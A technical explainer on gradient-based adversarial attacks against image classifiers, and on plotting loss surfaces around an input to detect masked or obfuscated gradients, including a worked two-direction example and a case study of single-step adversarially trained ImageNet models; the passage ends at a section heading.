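# Plotting a classifier's loss around its inputs to detect masked gradients

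## Gradient-based attacks and how a defense can mislead them

Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning classifier get them wrong. Researchers usually test a defense by following the gradient of the classifier's loss to search for adversarial examples and counting how often the search fails. A search may fail because there are no adversarial examples nearby, or because the gradient pointed it in the wrong direction. Plotting the loss on a small patch of inputs around a data point is one way to tell these cases apart.

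### Logits, loss and the ε-ball

The classifiers discussed here are neural networks. Each takes an image x, stored as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and returns one number per class. These numbers are the logits, z₁, z₂ and so on, and the network's answer is the class with the largest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

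Training needs a measure of how wrong the network is. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class t:

L(x, t) = −log pₜ = −zₜ + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The loss is close to zero when the network is confident and right, and it grows without limit as pₜ approaches zero. During training the images stay fixed and the network's weights change, but an attacker holds the weights fixed and changes the image. With the weights fixed, the loss forms a surface over the space of possible images, and the attacker searches for high points on it.

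An attacker who could replace the whole image would always succeed, so researchers limit how much it can change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example as a misclassified input within a small distance ε of a natural input x. The most common measure of distance is the largest change to any single pixel value, which makes the permitted inputs a box around x, called the ε-ball. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color photographs in ten classes, the usual ε is 8/255, or about 0.031. Each CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three color values each, so the box has 3,072 dimensions.

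Such a small box can contain so many errors because tiny changes add up. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows this with a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of its n inputs. Moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the score by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. With the CIFAR-10 figures, the shift is about 96 times the average size of a weight, although each input moves by only about 0.031. Random noise with a mean of zero doesn't change the score on average, so the attacker needs a way to find a good direction.

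### Two attacks that follow the gradient

The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each pixel value, the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. Goodfellow and his co-authors proposed an attack that keeps only the signs of these rates, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, t))

FGSM moves every pixel value by the full ε in a single step, unless the gradient for that pixel is exactly zero. This step increases the loss as much as possible if the loss is linear across the ε-ball, with the same gradient everywhere as at x. The attack is exact for logistic regression, a linear classifier. One such model had a 1.6% error rate at telling handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised it to 99%. Deep networks are only roughly linear, and Carlini and colleagues advise against using FGSM as the only test of a defense.

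Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one. Whenever a step leaves the ε-ball, the projection Π moves the point back to the nearest permitted input:

xₖ₊₁ = Π[xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₖ, t))]

PGD often starts its search from a random point in the ball. It assumes less than FGSM because the gradient has to be accurate only over the length of each step, and the loss surface may curve between steps. It still assumes that climbing from a typical starting point reaches a loss close to the maximum in the ball. FGSM and PGD are both first-order attacks, meaning that they use the gradient of the loss to choose which way to move.

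Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested that second assumption by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many local maxima that were far apart, but their loss values were tightly clustered, with no outliers. The team conjectured that no other first-order attack would find much higher maxima than PGD, though they acknowledged that isolated, much higher maxima could exist that their runs had missed. Their evidence comes from ordinary networks and networks trained against PGD, so it may not apply to a defense that gives the loss surface a different shape.

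### Adversarial training and the ceiling on robust accuracy

PGD is also the working part of a defense. Adversarial training fits the network to adversarial examples instead of, or alongside, the original images. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem over the network's weights θ:

minimize over θ: E₍ₓ,ₜ₎ [ maximum over x′ in the ε-ball of L(θ, x′, t) ]

E stands for the average over the data. The inner maximization is the attacker's problem of finding the worst permitted version of each image, and the outer minimization is the trainer's problem. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a network of useful size. The loss is not a concave function of the image, so gradient ascent can stop at a local maximum, and the box of permitted images has thousands of dimensions, too many to search exhaustively. The trainer instead uses the result of a short attack, such as the seven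 PGD steps Mądry's team used for CIFAR-10.

Evaluation depends on the same maximization. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack. If the attack finds a misclassified input inside the ε-ball, the image is vulnerable. If it finds none, the image may be safe, or the attack may have missed one. Robust accuracy on a test set is therefore an upper bound on the share of images that are actually safe.

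Stronger attacks lowered the measured accuracy of Mądry's CIFAR-10 network, though the network itself stayed the same. Its accuracy was 87.3% on unaltered test images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) defines a model's obscurity to an attack as the average loss at the true worst-case inputs minus the average loss the attack achieves. Ordinary test loss is an unbiased estimate of the model's expected loss, but loss under attack always errs toward making the model look more robust than it is. The error can be very large. With stronger attacks, Uesato's team reduced the accuracy of one ImageNet defense from 75% to 0%, and that of a CIFAR-10 defense from 75% to below 10%.

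Part of the problem is that each research team tunes its own attack. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. One of the four uses no gradients. On 49 models from published defenses, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one model, and for 13 models the difference exceeded 10 percentage points.

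Under AutoAttack, the accuracy of Mądry's CIFAR-10 model fell only from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%. AutoAttack is still the standard tool of RobustBench, the reference benchmark for such defenses, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). *VanillaBench* (2026) reports that the robust CIFAR-10 models it covers are 27% to 64% accurate under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255, compared with 82% to 94% on unaltered images.

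A lower bound on robust accuracy requires proving that no adversarial example exists around a given image. For one network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, this bound is close to the upper bound from attacks. Croce and Hein cite a proven minimum of 93.32% and measured 93.96% under AutoAttack. The network's designers had trained it with such proofs in mind. Carlini and colleagues point out that verifying networks in general is often computationally intractable even at modest sizes, and most published robust accuracies are only upper bounds.

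### Masked and obfuscated gradients

Some attacks fail for simple reasons, such as taking too few steps. Gradient masking is a more serious problem, in which adversarial examples exist but the defended model's gradients do not lead to them. Nicolas Papernot and colleagues used the term in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) for defenses that leave a model without useful gradients. They also showed how to get around such defenses by querying the defended model to train a substitute, computing adversarial examples on the substitute, and feeding those to the defended model.

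One target was an MNIST network trained on FGSM examples with ε = 0.15. FGSM at ε = 0.3 succeeded 10.12% of the time when it used the network's own gradients, and 38.54% of the time when the examples came from a substitute network. The attack did better with less information about the target because many adversarial examples remained, and the target's own gradients were poor at locating them.

Ian Goodfellow's note *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) lists several ways a gradient can become useless. It can be too small, point in the wrong direction or be too noisy. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, can also be poorly conditioned, which means that the function curves far more sharply in some directions than in others.

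A gradient that is too small is the easiest of these to produce, as the gradient of the cross-entropy loss makes plain:

∇ₓL = (pₜ − 1) ∇ₓzₜ + Σᵢ pᵢ ∇ₓzᵢ, summing over the wrong classes i ≠ t

Suppose a defender multiplies every logit by 1,000. The largest logit stays the largest, so the network classifies every image as before and the same adversarial examples exist. But on correctly classified images, pₜ is now almost 1 and the other probabilities are almost 0. Both terms of the gradient become so small that floating-point arithmetic rounds them to zero. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 model in which nearly every entry of the gradient was zero for this reason. Dividing its logits by a constant made PGD effective again.

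A defense can mislead gradient-based attacks without its designers intending it. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) observed in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that a network trained against a one-step attack can reach a low training loss either by becoming robust or by making that attack perform badly.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, use a narrower term for masking that follows from how a defense is built, as opposed to something the network picked up in training. They divide obfuscated gradients into three kinds:

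- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong. They come from operations that have no useful derivative, such as rounding pixel values to a few levels, or from numerical instability.
- Stochastic gradients come from defenses that randomize the network or its input on each run, so that one gradient reflects one random draw.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come mostly from defenses that run a network in a loop and feed each output back in as the next input. The chain of derivatives grows so long that their product shrinks to almost nothing or becomes enormous.

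"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defenses from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018. All nine papers argued, without proof, that their defenses were robust against attackers with full knowledge of the network. Seven of the defenses relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks broke six of those completely, leaving accuracies between 0% and 9%, and broke the seventh partially, leaving 55%. The other two defenses used adversarial training, and their claims held up. One kept 47% accuracy at ε = 0.031 and the other 15% at ε = 0.015. Nine papers from one conference are a small sample, but these had passed peer review, and several included attacks designed against their own defense.

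The attacks were often simple to repair. For a shattered gradient, the attacker runs the defense unchanged to get the output, but replaces the step that shatters the gradient with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. For randomized defenses, the team used expectation over transformation (EOT), which follows the gradient averaged over many random draws. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) had introduced EOT for physical objects, including a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labeled a rifle from most viewpoints.

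These are adaptive attacks, each designed for a particular defense, and designing one requires a suspicion about what is wrong. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner list some warning signs, any of which means that the attack is underperforming. A one-step attack may beat an iterative one, or an attack without access to the network's gradients may beat one that has it. Random sampling inside the ε-ball may find adversarial examples that a gradient-based attack missed. The success rate may fail to rise when ε is much larger, or fail to reach 100% when ε is unlimited. They caution that their list may not cover every case of masking.

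Gradient masking still occurs. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the evaluation literature, cites evidence that even TRADES, a well-established training method, masks gradients under certain choices of batch size, learning rate and loss weighting. The warning signs are all success rates over many images, so they can reveal that an attack's search went wrong but not what obstructed it. By plotting the loss around a single image, researchers can examine whether the surface there lets an attack that follows the gradient succeed.

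## How to plot the loss around an input and read the result

Each plot starts from one image and two directions in the space of images. The plotting program moves the image a little way along both directions, records the loss at each position, and draws the results as a surface or contour map. The method comes from studies of training, in which researchers plotted the loss over a network's weights.

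### From weights to inputs

To study training, researchers keep the data fixed, move the weights θ along two directions and plot the loss of each resulting network. *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* (2017) is a well-known example. Many researchers have taken a wide, flat valley around the trained weights as a sign that the network will do well on new data. *Adversarial Training Makes Weight Loss Landscape Sharper in Logistic Regression* (2021) uses weight plots to study how much robustness an adversarially trained model loses between its training data and new data.

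Masked gradients are a property of the loss as a function of the image x, so plotting the loss over the weights θ can't reveal them. For example, a defense might round each pixel value to one of a few levels before passing the image to the network. The loss is still a smooth function of θ, so a plot over the weights looks ordinary, but it is a step function of x, and its gradient with respect to x is zero almost everywhere.

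*Interpreting Adversarial Robustness* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) plots the loss over the weights and over the inputs for two networks with the same architecture, one trained ordinarily and the other adversarially. Both were about 90% accurate on CIFAR-10, but attacks with ε = 8/255 reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to 0.0% and the adversarially trained network's to 44.71%. The plots over the weights showed wide, flat valleys for both networks, with no obvious difference. The plots over the inputs showed the image in a small, steep valley for the ordinary network and in a broad, shallow one for the adversarially trained network.

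In a 2019 follow-up, *Interpreting and Evaluating Neural Network Robustness*, Yu, Qin and colleagues made input plots the default and found the same contrast in a pair of MNIST networks. Neither paper's comparison includes a network with masked gradients, so the plots only distinguish robust networks from fragile ones. Distinguishing robust networks from those that only look robust is harder.

Other researchers had already plotted network outputs over inputs. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues plotted the ten logits of an MNIST network as they moved one handwritten 4 along its sign-gradient direction. The logits changed nearly linearly, and the network misclassified the image over a wide range of step sizes. "Church window" plots, which *DeepAdversaries* (2021) attributes to Goodfellow and David Warde-Farley, color a plane of inputs by the class the network predicts. They can show where adversarial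 examples are, but not whether the loss slopes toward them.

In 2017, Tramèr and colleagues plotted the loss over a plane of inputs to make gradient masking visible. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye suggested such plots as a general way to evaluate defenses.

### The recipe

1. Choose an image x that the network classifies correctly, with true class t. Switch off dropout and any other randomness that belongs only to training.
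2. Choose two directions, d₁ and d₂. Each is a list of numbers with one entry per pixel value.
3. Choose a range for the coefficients a and b, and lay a regular grid over it.
4. At every grid point, compute L(x + a·d₁ + b·d₂, t).
5. Draw the loss as height or as contour lines, with x at the origin. Mark the ε-ball and the places where the network's answer changes.

In the most common version, d₁ is the sign-gradient direction, sign(∇ₓL(x, t)), and d₂ is a random sign direction. Engstrom and his co-authors used this pair, as does *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022). The program computes the gradient once, at x, and uses the same d₁ for the whole grid. Recomputing the gradient at each point would trace the path of an attack instead of a flat slice.

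A grid with 41 points on each side needs 1,681 evaluations of the loss. None of these requires a gradient, and a graphics processor can handle hundreds of small images at once, so a plot for a CIFAR-10 network usually takes seconds. This speed makes it practical to plot many images, which matters because the surfaces differ from one image to the next. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) plots the first five CIFAR-10 test images for three networks. Most of the surfaces are smooth, but the fifth image, a dog, gives a similar surface on all three networks, with a cliff on the two larger ones. A researcher who had plotted only the dog might have mistaken a feature of the image for a problem with the network.

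### Choosing the two directions

The plot shows the loss only on the plane defined by its two directions. The choice of directions therefore determines what you can learn from the plot.

FGSM moves the input x along the sign-gradient direction. The slope of the loss in that direction at x is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. If the loss keeps rising at roughly that rate all the way to ε, the gradient at x predicts the loss well along this path. If the loss levels off or falls, FGSM has overshot or followed a misleading gradient.

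A random sign direction serves as a comparison because it changes every pixel value by the same amount as the sign-gradient direction but does not depend on the loss. It is also nearly orthogonal to the sign-gradient direction without adjustment. A formula in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* gives a typical cosine similarity of about 0.014 for two random vectors in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image. A plot along a random direction can reveal noise, but it usually shows little of the slope and curvature that an attack could use.

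In 2018, Yu and colleagues compared a random direction with three attack directions around an image, using an undefended CIFAR-10 network. The network's prediction changed only after a long move in the random direction, but could change within a single gray level (1/255) along the attack directions.

Some plots use a second direction orthogonal to the first. If the first direction is the gradient, the loss has zero slope at x along the second, so any change in the loss along it close to x comes from curvature. *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues, 2020) instead used a direction orthogonal to the vector of the gradient's signs. The loss can have a nonzero slope along that direction, because the signs discard the sizes of the gradient's entries.

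*Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) uses a smoothed gradient, averaged over ten noisy copies of the image, as the first axis. The second axis is the part of the original gradient orthogonal to this average. When the gradient at x is erratic, smoothing can recover the broad trend of the surface, and the second axis then contains what the smoothing removed.

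If another attack has already found an adversarial example x′, the most informative second direction is the one from x to x′, d₂ = (x′ − x)/ε. The point (0, ε) on the plot is then x′, which the classifier is known to get wrong, and the plot shows whether the loss rises steadily toward it or has a dip that a gradient-based attack would have to cross. A dip doesn't prove that the gradients are masked. Mądry and colleagues found some adversarial examples in directions where the gradient at the original image implies that the loss will fall. They also found that the loss dips along the line between two local maxima but stays well above its value at a random point.

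When no adversarial example is known, another network's gradient is a good substitute because the defense doesn't affect it. For its second direction, Tramèr's team used the signed gradient of another ImageNet network whose adversarial examples also fooled the one under study.

### Distance, scale and clipping

The square outline of a typical plot doesn't match the ε-ball. Suppose that every entry of d₁ and d₂ is +1 or −1, and that the two directions agree on some pixels and disagree on others. At the point (a, b), a pixel value changes by |a + b| where they agree and by |a − b| where they disagree. The distance from x is the larger of the two:

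max(|a + b|, |a − b|) = |a| + |b|

The permitted inputs therefore form a diamond, |a| + |b| ≤ ε. On a square plot of half-width ε, the diamond touches the middle of each side and covers half the area. The square's corners lie 2ε from x, so the attacker cannot reach a peak there. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* draws this diamond on its plots, but many papers leave it out. A plot of half-width ε/2 lies inside the ball but stops halfway along the FGSM step.

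Units also vary. Engstrom's plots use pixel values from 0 to 1, while those from Yu's group use 0 to 255 for CIFAR-10, so 0.031 on one axis is the same distance as 8 on the other. *DeepAdversaries* points out that church window plots usually rescale each axis for each image, which makes images hard to compare. Plots that compare networks should use the same range of a and b and the same scale for the loss axis.

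The length of the direction vectors can change the scale of the plot by a factor of hundreds. *DRIFT* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) plots the loss of a randomized ImageNet defense along two random orthonormal directions, with a and b between −3/255 and 3/255. Each direction vector has length 1, which for a 224 × 224 color image is spread over 150,528 values, so a typical entry is about 1/388. At the edge of such a plot, a typical pixel value has moved by about 0.00003, roughly 1/500 of the 4/255 that the paper's attacks allow.

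The surface was smooth and almost flat, with a total change in loss of only 4 to 5 × 10⁻⁵. Guesmi and Shafique took this as a sign that the defense doesn't mask its gradients. But almost any differentiable network looks flat over such a small patch, so the plot is very weak evidence about the ε-ball. The plot's scale doesn't affect their separate measurements of attack success and gradient size.

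Grid spacing limits the detail a plot can show. From −8/255 to 8/255, a 41-point grid has a point every 0.4/255, and narrower features can fall between points. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) describes a network whose accuracy under FGSM dropped sharply at a step of 2/255 but stayed high at 6/255. A grid with a point every 6/255 would have missed the drop. Tramèr's team plotted the same plane at two scales, including a close-up of the area around x. Using both scales is sensible for any defense.

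Some grid points also contain pixel values below 0 or above 1. Clipping these values to [0, 1] makes every point a valid image, but it bends the slice. The effect is strongest for MNIST, where nearly all pixels are pure black or white. A black pixel can't get any darker, so it starts to change only when a·d₁ + b·d₂ becomes positive at that pixel. With sign vectors, this happens along the two diagonals of the plot, which cross at x. Clipping can therefore create creases through x that the network didn't cause. A second plot without clipping shows whether a crease comes from the network.

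### Choosing the loss and reading its level

The height of a cross-entropy surface often shows whether the network's answer is right. If the loss is below ln 2 ≈ 0.69, the true class has a probability above one half, so it is the most probable class and the answer is correct. If the loss is above ln K, where K is the number of classes, the true class has a probability below 1/K. Some other class must then have a probability above 1/K, so the answer is wrong.

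Between these two values, the loss alone doesn't show whether the prediction is correct. With ten classes, this uncertain range runs from 0.69 to 2.30. A true-class probability of 0.49 gives a loss of 0.71, and the prediction is wrong if another class has the remaining 0.51. A true-class probability of 0.11 gives a loss of 2.21, but the prediction is correct if the other nine classes share the rest equally. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the range extends to 6.91. With two classes it disappears, because both thresholds equal ln 2.

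The logit margin avoids this ambiguity:

S(x) = zₜ − max zᵢ over the wrong classes i ≠ t

The margin is positive when the answer is right and negative when it is wrong, so the zero contour is the exact decision boundary. Moving in a harmful direction lowers the margin and raises the loss. Both papers from Yu's group recommend plotting the margin, partly because cross-entropy plots can have large blank regions. The 2018 paper illustrates this with a ten-class network whose nine wrong logits are equal, so the loss at margin m is ln(1 + 9e⁻ᵐ). The loss falls from about 3.2 to 0.8 as the margin grows from −1 to 2, and is already below 0.1 at a margin of 5. Beyond that, the plot's color barely changes even as the image moves farther from the boundary.

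The loss function can also change how rough a surface looks. Sriramanan and colleagues plotted two loss functions for one network trained on FGSM examples. The first was a margin computed from probabilities instead of logits. The second added to this margin 25 times the squared distance between the network's probabilities for the altered and original images, and its surface was smoother. An attack on the same network might therefore get stuck on one loss but make progress on the other, so a plot meant to explain why an attack failed should use the loss the attack was designed to increase.

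### Randomized defenses and fixed seeds

If a defense is randomized and every grid point gets its own random draw, neighboring points differ by chance and the surface looks jagged, even if the average loss is smooth. Fixing the random seed gives every point the same draw, so the plot shows the loss for just one of the networks the defense might use. Averaging over many draws, as in expectation over transformation (EOT), approximates the expected loss.

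A plot with fresh draws at each point shows the loss an attack faces if it uses one draw per step, while a plot of the average shows whether EOT would give the attack a usable slope. A plot from a single fixed draw can be smooth even if the loss is noisy for an attack that uses fresh draws. Guesmi and Shafique averaged 128 draws at each point and used the same draws throughout the grid, which took 1,681 × 128 = 215,168 evaluations. Averaging 128 independent draws reduces the random error by a factor of about 11. The gradient that sets d₁ needs the same averaging, or the first axis will be partly random.

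### Five shapes to look for

- A smooth slope rises steadily from x, and the gradient at x predicts the rise fairly well. The slope can be steep, as in an undefended network, or gentle, as in a robust one. In both cases a first-order attack can climb it.
- A sharp bend close to x means that the gradient there describes only a tiny area. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) reports sharp curvature near the data points of models with masked gradients, and none in models trained with its own regularizers. A small random step before the attack computes its gradient may be enough to escape the bend.
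- Many bumps create local maxima where an attack can stop too early. More steps, different step sizes and new random starting points all help to test for this.
- Noise makes the loss jump between neighboring grid points. *Keep It Real* (2025) takes the spiky surface of one compression-based defense as a sign of some gradient masking. If the cause is randomness, averaging over draws should smooth the surface. If it remains rough, the defense may be shattering its gradients.
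- A plateau has almost no slope, so the attack gets no direction to follow. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes overconfident classifiers whose gradients came out as exactly zero.

A plateau is the easiest of these to misread, because a truly robust network also has a flat surface. In the margin plots from Yu's group, the robust MNIST network's margin stayed high and flat until the pixel changes reached about 0.3, the ε used in its training. If a cross-entropy plot is flat, the margin plot can show whether the boundary is far away or the loss has saturated. Multiplying a network's logits inflates the margin but doesn't move the zero contour, so the height of the plateau means little on its own.

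An attack can also fail on a smooth loss surface. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) examines four images on which PGD failed despite 200 steps and 20 restarts. The MultiTargeted attack, which aims at each wrong class in turn, found adversarial examples for all four. The surfaces were fairly smooth, but over a large part of the ε-ball the slope led PGD toward one side of the plot and away from another. The paper calls the smoothness "(weak) additional evidence" against gradient masking. The plots' axes were the worst direction PGD had found and a random direction, so the plots weren't designed to include the adversarial examples PGD had missed.

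Success rates over many images are a useful check on the plots. If a sharp bend in the loss is misleading FGSM, PGD should reach a much higher loss within the same ε-ball. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* reports only a small gap between the two attacks for its own models, and the average loss under each attack rises steadily with ε.

### A worked example with two directions

A small formula can reproduce the sharp-bend problem. Suppose a classifier has two classes, and that a and b run from 0 to 1 in units of ε. Let the loss on the slice be

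L(a, b) = 0.3 + 0.5a − 0.4a² + 1.2b²

The gradient of the loss within the slice is (0.5 − 0.8a, 2.4b). At the original image, where a = b = 0, the gradient is (0.5, 0), so a gradient step from there moves only along a. With two classes, the classifier's prediction is correct where the loss is below ln 2 ≈ 0.69 and wrong where it is above.

| Point (a, b) | Loss predicted from the gradient at x | Actual loss | Network's answer |
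|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.30 | 0.30 | Correct |
| (0.625, 0) | 0.61 | 0.46 | Correct |
| (1, 0) | 0.80 | 0.40 | Correct |
| (0, 0.25) | 0.30 | 0.38 | Correct |
| (0, 1) | 0.30 | 1.50 | Wrong |

Along a, the loss peaks at 0.46 and falls back to 0.40 at a full step, so the one-step attack fails, although extrapolating from the gradient gives a loss of 0.80, which would fool the classifier. Taking smaller steps doesn't help an attack that starts exactly at x, because the slope along b is zero everywhere on the a-axis and gradient ascent within the slice stops at the peak of 0.46. A line plot along the gradient would also make the classifier look safe.

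The adversarial example is at (0, 1), where the loss is 1.5. It is permitted because |a| + |b| = 1 in units of ε. The plot shows it as a steep rise in loss along the second axis, on one side of x.

An attack can find the same wall by moving slightly sideways before it computes a gradient. At (0, 0.25), the gradient is (0.5, 0.6), so the loss already rises faster along b, the harmful direction, than along a. The loss at that point is only 0.38, lower than the peak along a, so the sideways step looks like a poor move until the attack computes the gradient again. The slope along b increases with b, and further steps lead toward the wall.

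## Sharp curvature: ImageNet models trained on single-step attacks

A real network has a sharp bend similar to the one in the worked example. Tramèr and colleagues examined an ImageNet classifier that other researchers had trained to withstand one-step attacks. It withstood them well, but mostly because the loss surface around each image made those attacks miss.

### The network and its first test results

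ImageNet is a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied adversarial training to it at a time when most such work used small datasets. They trained Inception v3, a convolutional image classifier, on batches of 32 images and replaced 16 images in each batch with adversarial versions. The attack was a variant of FGSM called Step-LL, which moves the image toward the class that the network considers least likely, y_LL:

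x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y_LL))

*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) introduced attacks that target the least likely class, because ordinary attacks on ImageNet often cause trivial mistakes, such as confusing two breeds of sled dog. Kurakin's team found that training with one fixed ε made a network robust only to that ε, so they drew a new ε for each image, up to 16 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale.

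At ε = 16, the adversarially trained network was 73.9% accurate under Step-LL, close to its 77.6% on unaltered images. A standard Inception v3 was 29.5% accurate under the same attack. But an iterative version of the attack that took 20 small steps reduced the adversarially trained network's accuracy to 1.5%, hardly better than the standard network's 0.7%.

Kurakin and colleagues reported both results but concluded that resisting one-step attacks still gave the network some indirect protection against attackers who can't inspect it. Such attackers have to compute adversarial examples on another network and hope that they transfer. Iterative examples transferred poorly. Only 13% of those that fooled one Inception v3 also fooled a second copy, compared with 56% for FGSM.

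Kurakin's team saw a hint of trouble when a network trained on FGSM examples was more accurate under FGSM at ε = 16 (87.0%) than on unaltered images (76.6%). They called this label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute its perturbation, and they believed the network had learned to recognize the resulting pattern. The effect vanished when they switched to Step-LL, which doesn't use the true label.

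*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) found the same effect in attacks made without true labels. It suggests another possible explanation, which is that a small step along the gradient computed at the unaltered image can slightly lower the loss. If so, the attack helps the network by moving the image in the wrong direction, and hiding the true label doesn't necessarily prevent that.

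### Two ways to minimize the training loss

Adversarial training is supposed to minimize the worst loss in the ε-ball. Training on a one-step attack replaces that worst case with the attack's output, x₁:

minimize over θ: E₍ₓ,ₜ₎ [ L(θ, x₁(θ), t) ]

The weights θ appear twice in this formula. They set the loss at the attacked image, and they also set the gradient that determines which image the attack produces. Tramèr and colleagues point out that a sufficiently flexible network can therefore reach a minimum in at least two very different ways:

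- **Real robustness.** The loss is low everywhere in the ε-ball, so L(x₁) ≈ max L ≈ 0.
- **A degenerate minimum.** The loss is low at x₁ but high elsewhere in the ball, so L(x₁) ≪ max L. The gradient at x is a poor guide to the rest of the surface, and the one-step attack lands somewhere harmless.

The training loss is the same in both cases, so the trainer can't use it to tell them apart. Tramèr's team compares the degenerate minimum to reward hacking, in which a learning system scores well on its formal objective in a way its designers didn't intend.

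Good results against a one-step attack could also come from ordinary overfitting, if the network learned to resist perturbations that still cause errors in other networks. To test this, the team computed Step-LL perturbations on one network and applied them to another. Inception ResNet v2, a larger standard classifier, misclassified 19.6% of unaltered images. Its error rate rose to 38.0% with perturbations from the standard Inception v3, but only to 30.8% with perturbations from the adversarially trained one.

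The perturbations themselves had become weaker. They also caused fewer errors on an adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2 (25.7% instead of 30.3%). This makes it less likely that they transferred badly only because adversarial training had made the source network unlike its targets.

Transfer in the opposite direction contradicted Kurakin's conclusion about attackers without access to the model. The adversarially trained Inception v3 had a top-1 error rate (the share of images for which its highest-ranked class is wrong) of 22.0% on unaltered images. Step-LL raised this to 26.6% when it used the network's own gradient, and to 36.3% when it used the gradient of a standard Inception v4. Papernot's team had likewise attacked an MNIST network more successfully through a substitute than with the network's own gradient.

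### A plot with a known harmful direction

The transferred attack also gave Tramèr and colleagues a second axis for their plot. They computed the loss of the adversarially trained Inception v3 at

x + a·g + b·h

where g is the network's own sign-gradient direction and h is the signed gradient of another Inception model. The a-axis is the path of a one-step attack on the network, and the b-axis is the path of an attack already known to transfer to it. A random second axis would have required no such knowledge, but it might have missed the harmful region.

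Tramèr's team drew this plane at two scales. The wide view covers the distances an attack travels, and the close-up covers the area right around x, where the attack computes its gradient. The loss curves sharply near x, and the slope there poorly predicts the loss farther away. They describe the sharp curvature as a local artifact that can hide the true direction of steepest ascent.

The team found similar surfaces around other ImageNet images, using Inception v4 for the second axis, and around inputs to an MNIST network trained on FGSM examples. These surfaces cover only a few images, so the team also took measurements over many more.

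### Measuring how badly the gradient misleads

The table compares the standard and adversarially trained versions of Inception v3.

| Average measurement | Standard | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the best loss found that Step-LL reached | 19% | 7% |
| Cosine similarity of one-step and multi-step perturbations | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Size (norm) of the loss gradient | 0.10 | 0.17 |

The first row is the approximation ratio, which is the loss after the one-step attack divided by the highest loss that an iterative attack found. Tramèr and colleagues averaged it over 1,000 random test images. The figures must be the share of the highest loss that the one-step attack reached, with lower being worse, because they treat the drop from 19% to 7% as a deterioration. Their wording, that the attack "gets within 19% of the optimum loss", would normally mean that it fell 19% short. The true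 maximum loss may be higher than the best loss found, so the true ratios may be lower.

An attack can succeed even at a ratio of 19%, because cross-entropy has no upper limit and misclassifying an image takes only enough loss to cross the decision boundary. The standard network misclassified 69.6% of images under this attack. For Inception ResNet v2, the ratio fell from 17% in the standard network to 8% in the adversarially trained one.

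Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of the one-step and multi-step perturbations match. On a perfectly linear loss surface, the two perturbations would be very similar. They were already about 83° apart on the standard network and about 89° apart on the adversarially trained one, so the one-step attack moved in a direction that had little to do with where the stronger multi-step attack ended up.

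Adversarial training increased the gradient norm by 70% on average. This counts against another possible explanation for a low approximation ratio, a flat surface like the one that scaled-up logits produce. The gradient was strong, but it was accurate only very close to x.

The team repeated the ratio measurement on small MNIST networks, using FGSM with ε = 0.3. In two convolutional networks, adversarial training reduced the ratio from 17% and 25% to 0%. In a third, which used input dropout (randomly blanking out some of the pixels during training), the ratio fell from 25% to 8%. Without input dropout, the ratio for the same design fell from 23% to 1%.

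Tramèr's team suggests that the random blanking made the degenerate minimum harder to reach by varying the perturbations the network saw. But input dropout gave only marginal benefits in the other MNIST designs, and the team left it out of the ImageNet networks because earlier work had found that it significantly reduced accuracy on ImageNet.

### A random step before the gradient step

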